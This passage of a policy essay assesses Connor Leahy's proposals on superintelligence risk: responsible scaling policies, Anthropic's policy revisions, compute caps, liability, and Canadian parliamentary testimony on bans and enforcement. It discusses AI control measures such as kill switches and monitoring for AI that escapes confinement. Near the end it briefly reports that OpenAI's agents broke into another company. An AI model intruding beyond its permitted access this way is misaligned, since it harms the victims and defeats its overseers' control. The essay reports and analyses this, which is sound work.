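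Christiano made more modest claims for the policies. He thought a very good responsible scaling policy might cut the risk tenfold, but that voluntary policies could not replace regulation and that people could reasonably object to calling a 1 per cent chance of extinction "responsible". He agreed that a worldwide, enforced pause that also covered hardware would reduce the risk further. He thought a pause in the West alone might not, because chips would continue to accumulate, allowing development to catch up faster later, and development might move to countries with laxer rules.

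By early 2025, one reader of Hubinger's essay still thought RSPs were useful but had concluded that voluntary ones were not pauses done right. He thought it unlikely that a company would pause on its own until it reached a reasonable level of safety, and he complained that even Anthropic had not set out its ASL-4 requirements. Hubinger later rejected a similar criticism, saying that the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against them. However, the thresholds determine when new safeguards become necessary and don't define the safeguards themselves.

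### What happened to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. The main change came in version 3.0, in February 2026, when the company moved away from its hard commitment to pause. Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, about which Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

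Anthropic broke no rule by revising its policy. It had always kept the right to do so, and had warned that it might drop commitments that its competitors didn't match. Critics had objected to exactly this, and the revision supports their objection. It also exposes a flaw in Hubinger's argument, because a promise about future models becomes hard to keep once those models arrive, and the company can still change it then.

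One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A company crosses it when it makes two years' progress in one, measured at its earlier pace, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain. In a filing to investors on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based that judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

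Zinner describes how difficult it had been to measure the acceleration. In August Anthropic reported that it was less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that the figures implied 1.97 and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. Anthropic also told investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after the fact. Leahy's worry about missed dangers looks reasonable here, even though this measured the company's pace and did not test a particular model. To its credit, Anthropic acted on a forecast without waiting for benchmarks to confirm it, but outsiders can't check the decision because the company has kept some of the forecasts secret.

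Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans at this stage include recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and doing more security research. This supports the complaint that RSPs are written on the assumption that scaling will continue.

The claim that RSPs delay binding law has held up less well. GovAI says such policies provided a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Leahy and Alfour had wanted laws that would stop the race, which none of these does, but legislators did build on the companies' promises, much as Hubinger and Christiano had hoped.

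Leahy was also too sure that no company would ask for restraint. In 2024 he said that if he were Amodei, he would go to the president, admit that he couldn't stop alone and ask for help in stopping everyone. In September 2026 Amodei publicly called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and in November he proposed legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the proposals include compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators working inside the labs and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei still falls well short of what Leahy wanted. He expects progress to keep seeming fast, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's October prospectus as a plan to win through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

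Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but a month later it did, to some extent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that it was also moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety-related projects. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) reposted that passage on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

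The delay is evidence against Leahy's view that companies in a race just follow their incentives. It is also close to the original RSP's promise to put safeguards in place before training. But Amodei presented it as a new decision to hold the company to a higher standard, and Anthropic could have decided otherwise. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) what he thought was still missing from earlier temporary changes of pace: "We need predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

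## What did he ask governments to do, and what came of it?

In 2023 Leahy mainly asked governments for a compute cap and strict liability. A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power anyone may use to train one AI model. Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its product does even if nobody can prove carelessness. He later tried starting with a far more ordinary proposal, and by the end of 2025 he wanted an international ban on superintelligence.

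### Deepfakes first

In January 2024 Leahy went to Davos, where the World Economic Forum holds its annual meeting, to speak about deepfakes, realistic fake images made with AI. People were already making sexual deepfakes of women and girls without their consent on a huge scale. In an interview for TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*, he said that starting with deepfakes made political sense because nearly everyone agrees they are bad.

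Leahy also thought deepfakes and AGI were the same kind of problem, because in both cases somebody builds a powerful tool, it spreads, and a law that punishes only the end user does little good. Countries already punish people who produce, distribute or host child sexual abuse material, as well as those who view it. He wanted the law on deepfakes to be as broad, with compensation for victims and possible criminal charges for the people who build the tools.

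His interviewer pointed out that people often can't tell from an image which system made it. Leahy replied that the law needn't catch every offender, because the risk of punishment would change developers' decisions. If a developer has a 1 in 100 chance of getting caught, a penalty of more than 100 times the expected gain means the developer can expect to lose by releasing the tool. Such a penalty would deter a company with money to lose, but it would be less effective against a student who posts code online.

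Liability doesn't work at all against superintelligence because it takes effect after the harm, when victims sue and other developers take note. If Leahy is right about superintelligence, no courts will be left by then. Regulating deepfakes could give legislators practice at holding developers responsible, but they would need a different kind of law for AGI.

Leahy proposed a moratorium on the largest training runs, enforced by a compute cap in a binding international agreement. Countries would promise, "at least for some time period", not to build computers above a certain size or run AI experiments that used more than a set amount of computing. That amount is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the seconds they run. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed for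 100 days would do about 9 × 10²⁵. An inspector can estimate that figure from chip purchases and electricity use, without judging how capable the model is.

Leahy liked the cap because regulators could measure it objectively. He also said that only a few companies could run such experiments, all of them in law-abiding Western countries, and that Microsoft would obey a legal limit on size.

However, a cap on computing would not stop developers from building more capable systems with more efficient algorithms. Leahy thought somebody might discover algorithms a thousand times more efficient than today's. A developer could then stay within the cap and build a system that now takes a thousand times as much computing as the cap allows. Leahy told TIME that the cap and the deepfake law were only first steps.

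### From a cap to a ban

ControlAI published a fuller plan, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote it with three colleagues. Leahy, who later recommended it in his roadmap, was not one of the authors. It has three stages:

1. **Safety.** Governments stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They ban AI that improves AI and AI that can break out of the systems confining it, and they require licences for large training runs.
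2. **Stability.** A treaty and new international bodies keep countries from gaining an advantage by breaking the ban.
3. **Flourishing.** Scientists work out how to build very powerful AI that stays under human control.

Compute limits have a smaller role here than in the TIME interview, as one way to enforce a ban. By late 2025 Leahy had also stopped talking about a set period. He wanted the ban because there was no scientific consensus that anyone could build superintelligence without risking human extinction, which implies that the ban should last until such a consensus exists.

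### The testimony in Ottawa

On 1 December 2025, Leahy and Alfour appeared for an hour before the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee. Openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* names the speakers and shows that Alfour gave several of the answers a reader might credit to Leahy.

Leahy argued that bitter rivals can agree quickly when a danger threatens them both. His first example was the hole in the ozone layer, which scientists reported in 1985. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals responsible, and every country eventually ratified it. They also signed a nuclear disarmament treaty that year.

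Governments can reach such agreements, but the ozone case was easier. Scientists had measured the hole, chemical companies could sell substitutes, and no army depended on aerosol cans. The nuclear treaty is the better comparison because both sides gave up weapons they valued. They could do so because inspectors could count missiles. Leahy did not explain to the committee how inspectors would check a ban on superintelligence.

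He then made three recommendations:

1. Canada should publicly recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security that could cause human extinction.
2. It should start negotiating an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. The agreement should also restrict and monitor precursors, the steps that bring superintelligence closer, such as recursive self-improvement.
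3. It should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on Canadian soil.

Canada would lose little by doing the first and third, since none of the companies leading the race is Canadian. The second would do the most to stop the development of superintelligence, but it depends on other countries.

The recommendations still included liability, but for a different purpose. When the Conservative MP Michael Barrett asked about deepfakes and cyber-attacks, Alfour recommended strong liability for systems that people can still withdraw and control of development for systems that they can't. This distinction fixes the weakness in the TIME proposal. Leahy added that liability should fall on whoever in the supply chain is best placed to prevent the harm, meaning the companies.

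He also told the committee that he wanted to keep AI's benefits and "continue forward into more powerful applications", not halt all AI. A law would therefore have to define the limit of permitted development. Leahy's definition of superintelligence is hard to use for this, because it covers only systems that can act beyond human control. A company could escape the ban by claiming that its system would be under control, and nobody could disprove this until the system existed.

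Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer, had raised a similar worry with the same committee the week before. He doubted that a moratorium on a technology that "we're unable to define" was wise, and preferred to deal first with the AI already in use (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2025).

### What if Russia or China refuse?

Another Conservative, Gabriel Hardy, asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped. Barrett asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out of a treaty. Alfour told them both that every country loses once superintelligence exists. Before that point, he said, "there is an actual race", because a country that can still control its AI gains a great deal from making it stronger.

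Alfour was right to concede this, but it makes the treaty much harder to get. Governments would have to give up real military and economic advantages today to avoid a later danger that some of them doubt. He said things would go badly without an agreement. He didn't say what Canada should do if it couldn't get one, or whether, as Barrett had suggested, friendly AI models could defend the country against hostile ones.

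Leahy had faced a similar objection on LessWrong, where a reader thought he had misjudged China's part in the race. He replied that American companies had driven the race alone before others joined. That may be historically accurate, but it doesn't help his policy. In January 2024 he could argue that Western laws would reach every company that mattered. If others have joined the race, Western laws are not enough.

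### How can anyone police software?

Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, agreed with the witnesses about the risk but saw a problem with their nuclear comparison. He said that borders matter for weapons, whereas people can use a neural network anywhere in the world.

Leahy agreed that the world had been lucky with nuclear weapons, because uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are hard to build and fairly easy to spot. Data centres share some of those features, but a finished model is a computer file, and once copies spread, probably nobody can ever delete them all. He admitted that export controls on software had a poor record. He therefore argued that governments have to act while a model is still in training and depends on a large building full of chips.

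This holds only as long as training needs such a building, the one part of the process that inspectors can see. A far more efficient algorithm would remove that need. Alfour also wanted limits on releasing models openly, because nobody can take them back. Leahy knew this from experience, having helped EleutherAI give its models away.

### Why not build an off-switch now?

The Bloc Québécois MP Luc Thériault asked about a proposal the committee had heard five days earlier from Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment organization. Bourgon had said that governments lacked the political will to stop frontier AI. He wanted them to build an "off-switch" anyway, meaning the technical equipment, institutions and laws that would let them restrict AI development if they later decided to.

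Leahy said he didn't know the specific proposal. He saw value in "stop buttons", mostly for social and political reasons. He told the MPs about an employee of a large technology company who said the company could not shut down all its servers because nobody knew where they all were. But he warned against waiting until a superintelligence appeared, because by then it would be too late.

Bourgon's off-switch was meant to stop development before anyone built a superintelligence, and a ban would need much the same mechanisms. The two men differed mainly over whether to ask governments first to decide on a ban, as Leahy wanted, or to build the ability to enforce one, as Bourgon wanted. A government could start on both at once.

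MIRI had also gone further than Leahy on the practical details. Its model treaty, published that autumn, calls for a coalition led by the United States and China and is designed to work without trust between them. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, track AI chips, and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At full speed, 16 of those chips would need about two years to reach the limit, so a cheat with a small hidden cluster would make slow progress. The treaty would also prohibit some research, because better algorithms could defeat the limits on computing. The research ban would be much harder to verify, since research can be done on a whiteboard.

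### How do you regulate a moving target?

Thériault then asked how governments could restrict precursors. Alfour answered that some are hardware, such as data centres and chip supplies, and others are software, such as particular kinds of AI system and the programs people build around them. He called the category a moving target because, as technology improves, superintelligence gets easier to build and more things count as precursors. For now, he suggested stopping research programmes that aim at superintelligence, limiting open releases and fitting every data centre with a kill switch.

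This answer was candid but incomplete. If the list of precursors keeps growing, somebody needs the authority to update it, and Alfour did not tell the MPs who that should be or what would keep the list from covering ordinary computing. His opening statement offered a better place to start, AI that does AI research without human oversight. It has few uses besides making AI stronger, so a restriction on it would be narrower, and countries would give up less than by restricting data centres or hacking tools. Those have other uses, so he thought countries should restrict them only jointly.

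### A softer list for the Senate

On 15 April 2026, a few weeks after he announced his move to ControlAI, Leahy testified by video to Canada's Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications. He repeated his first two recommendations, this time without mentioning precursors, and replaced the third (*Evidence*, 2026).

| | January 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main demand** | Moratorium on the largest training runs, for a time | International prohibition of superintelligence, with limits on precursors | International prohibition of superintelligence |
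| **Large computers** | None above a set size | A kill switch in every data centre (Alfour) | No slowdown in building data centres |
| **Action at home** | Liability for developers | Ban on developing superintelligence in Canada | Close monitoring and scenario planning |

Leahy's answers to senators went further than the new list. He said that attempting to build superintelligence should be illegal and that governments should enforce this. He wanted a "trust-but-verify regime", in which countries ban the technology at home, check on one another and use sanctions or other means to punish those who don't comply. He also said that countries should have the right to defend themselves against rogue states, much as they respond to weapons of mass destruction.

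That finally answered Barrett's question about countries that refuse: other governments would use force as a last resort. Using force this way is hard to reconcile with Leahy's belief that people may not recognise the first superintelligence until it is too late. A government that can't recognise a superintelligence can't know when to strike, and might attack a harmless data centre belonging to a nuclear power.

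Leahy's view of data centres changed most. In 2024 he wanted an international limit on the size of computers. In 2026 he told senators that slowing construction would mainly push computing power, and the companies with it, out of the West. The positions are compatible if the limit required everyone to stop together and his warning was about the West stopping alone. But his warning also implies that it matters who is ahead, at least until superintelligence arrives.

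Leahy's most practical suggestion was to license superintelligence like nuclear reactors, whose designers must show a regulator in detail why a reactor is safe before they may build it. He admitted that nobody could currently make such a case for superintelligence, so the rule would act as a ban until the science improved. It would also give companies a reason to fund that science.

Emily Laidlaw, a specialist in cybersecurity law who testified beside him, agreed that the law should include some "no-go zones" for AI. She was less hopeful about a worldwide agreement and preferred compatible laws among like-minded countries. Such laws would be easier to achieve, but they would leave out the countries Barrett was worried about.

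### What came of it

Leahy told the senators that his colleagues in Britain had built a coalition of more than 100 members of Parliament who wanted binding regulation. The Guardian had reported that figure in December 2025, but for a group that included peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as MPs. That is still a large number for a small non-profit to recruit, and the credit belongs mostly to ControlAI's British staff, since Leahy was then an adviser. The group wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems, which fall well short of a ban.

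ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months. Samuel Buteau, who leads its work in Canada, briefed 34 of them in February 2026. Accepting a briefing did not commit them to anything.

Leahy doesn't deserve much credit for the ethics committee's inquiry either. Thériault, who proposed it, said that reading the "Statement on Superintelligence" had shocked him, but the words he cited, about pandemics and nuclear war, come from the "Statement on AI Risk", which Leahy had signed in 2023. The "Statement on Superintelligence" called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute published it in October 2025, after the committee had adopted the motion for its study on 17 September.

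He was also one of several witnesses with a similar message. Besides Bourgon, the committee heard Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist David Krueger. Openparliament.ca lists all three for a single meeting early in 2026. Days later, on 5 February, the committee questioned Evan Solomon, the AI minister (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). According to Thériault, Solomon had earlier not wanted to come.

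Canada still had no law specifically regulating AI in April 2026, as Laidlaw told the Senate. On 1 December, exactly a year after Leahy testified to MPs, Legree (2026) reported interest from several parties in a permanent committee on AI, in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda*. A committee would give AI more of Parliament's time, but that is much less than negotiating a treaty.

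The proposal closest to Leahy's demands was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the United States in September 2026. It has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Leahy had by then spoken to many American lawmakers from both main parties, so he may have helped build support for such a bill. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company that summer, and the bill's sponsors would have known without Leahy that people were worried.

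The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Thériault had found the same problem in Ottawa. A list of precursors broad enough to catch superintelligence early may also cover everyday products. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress.
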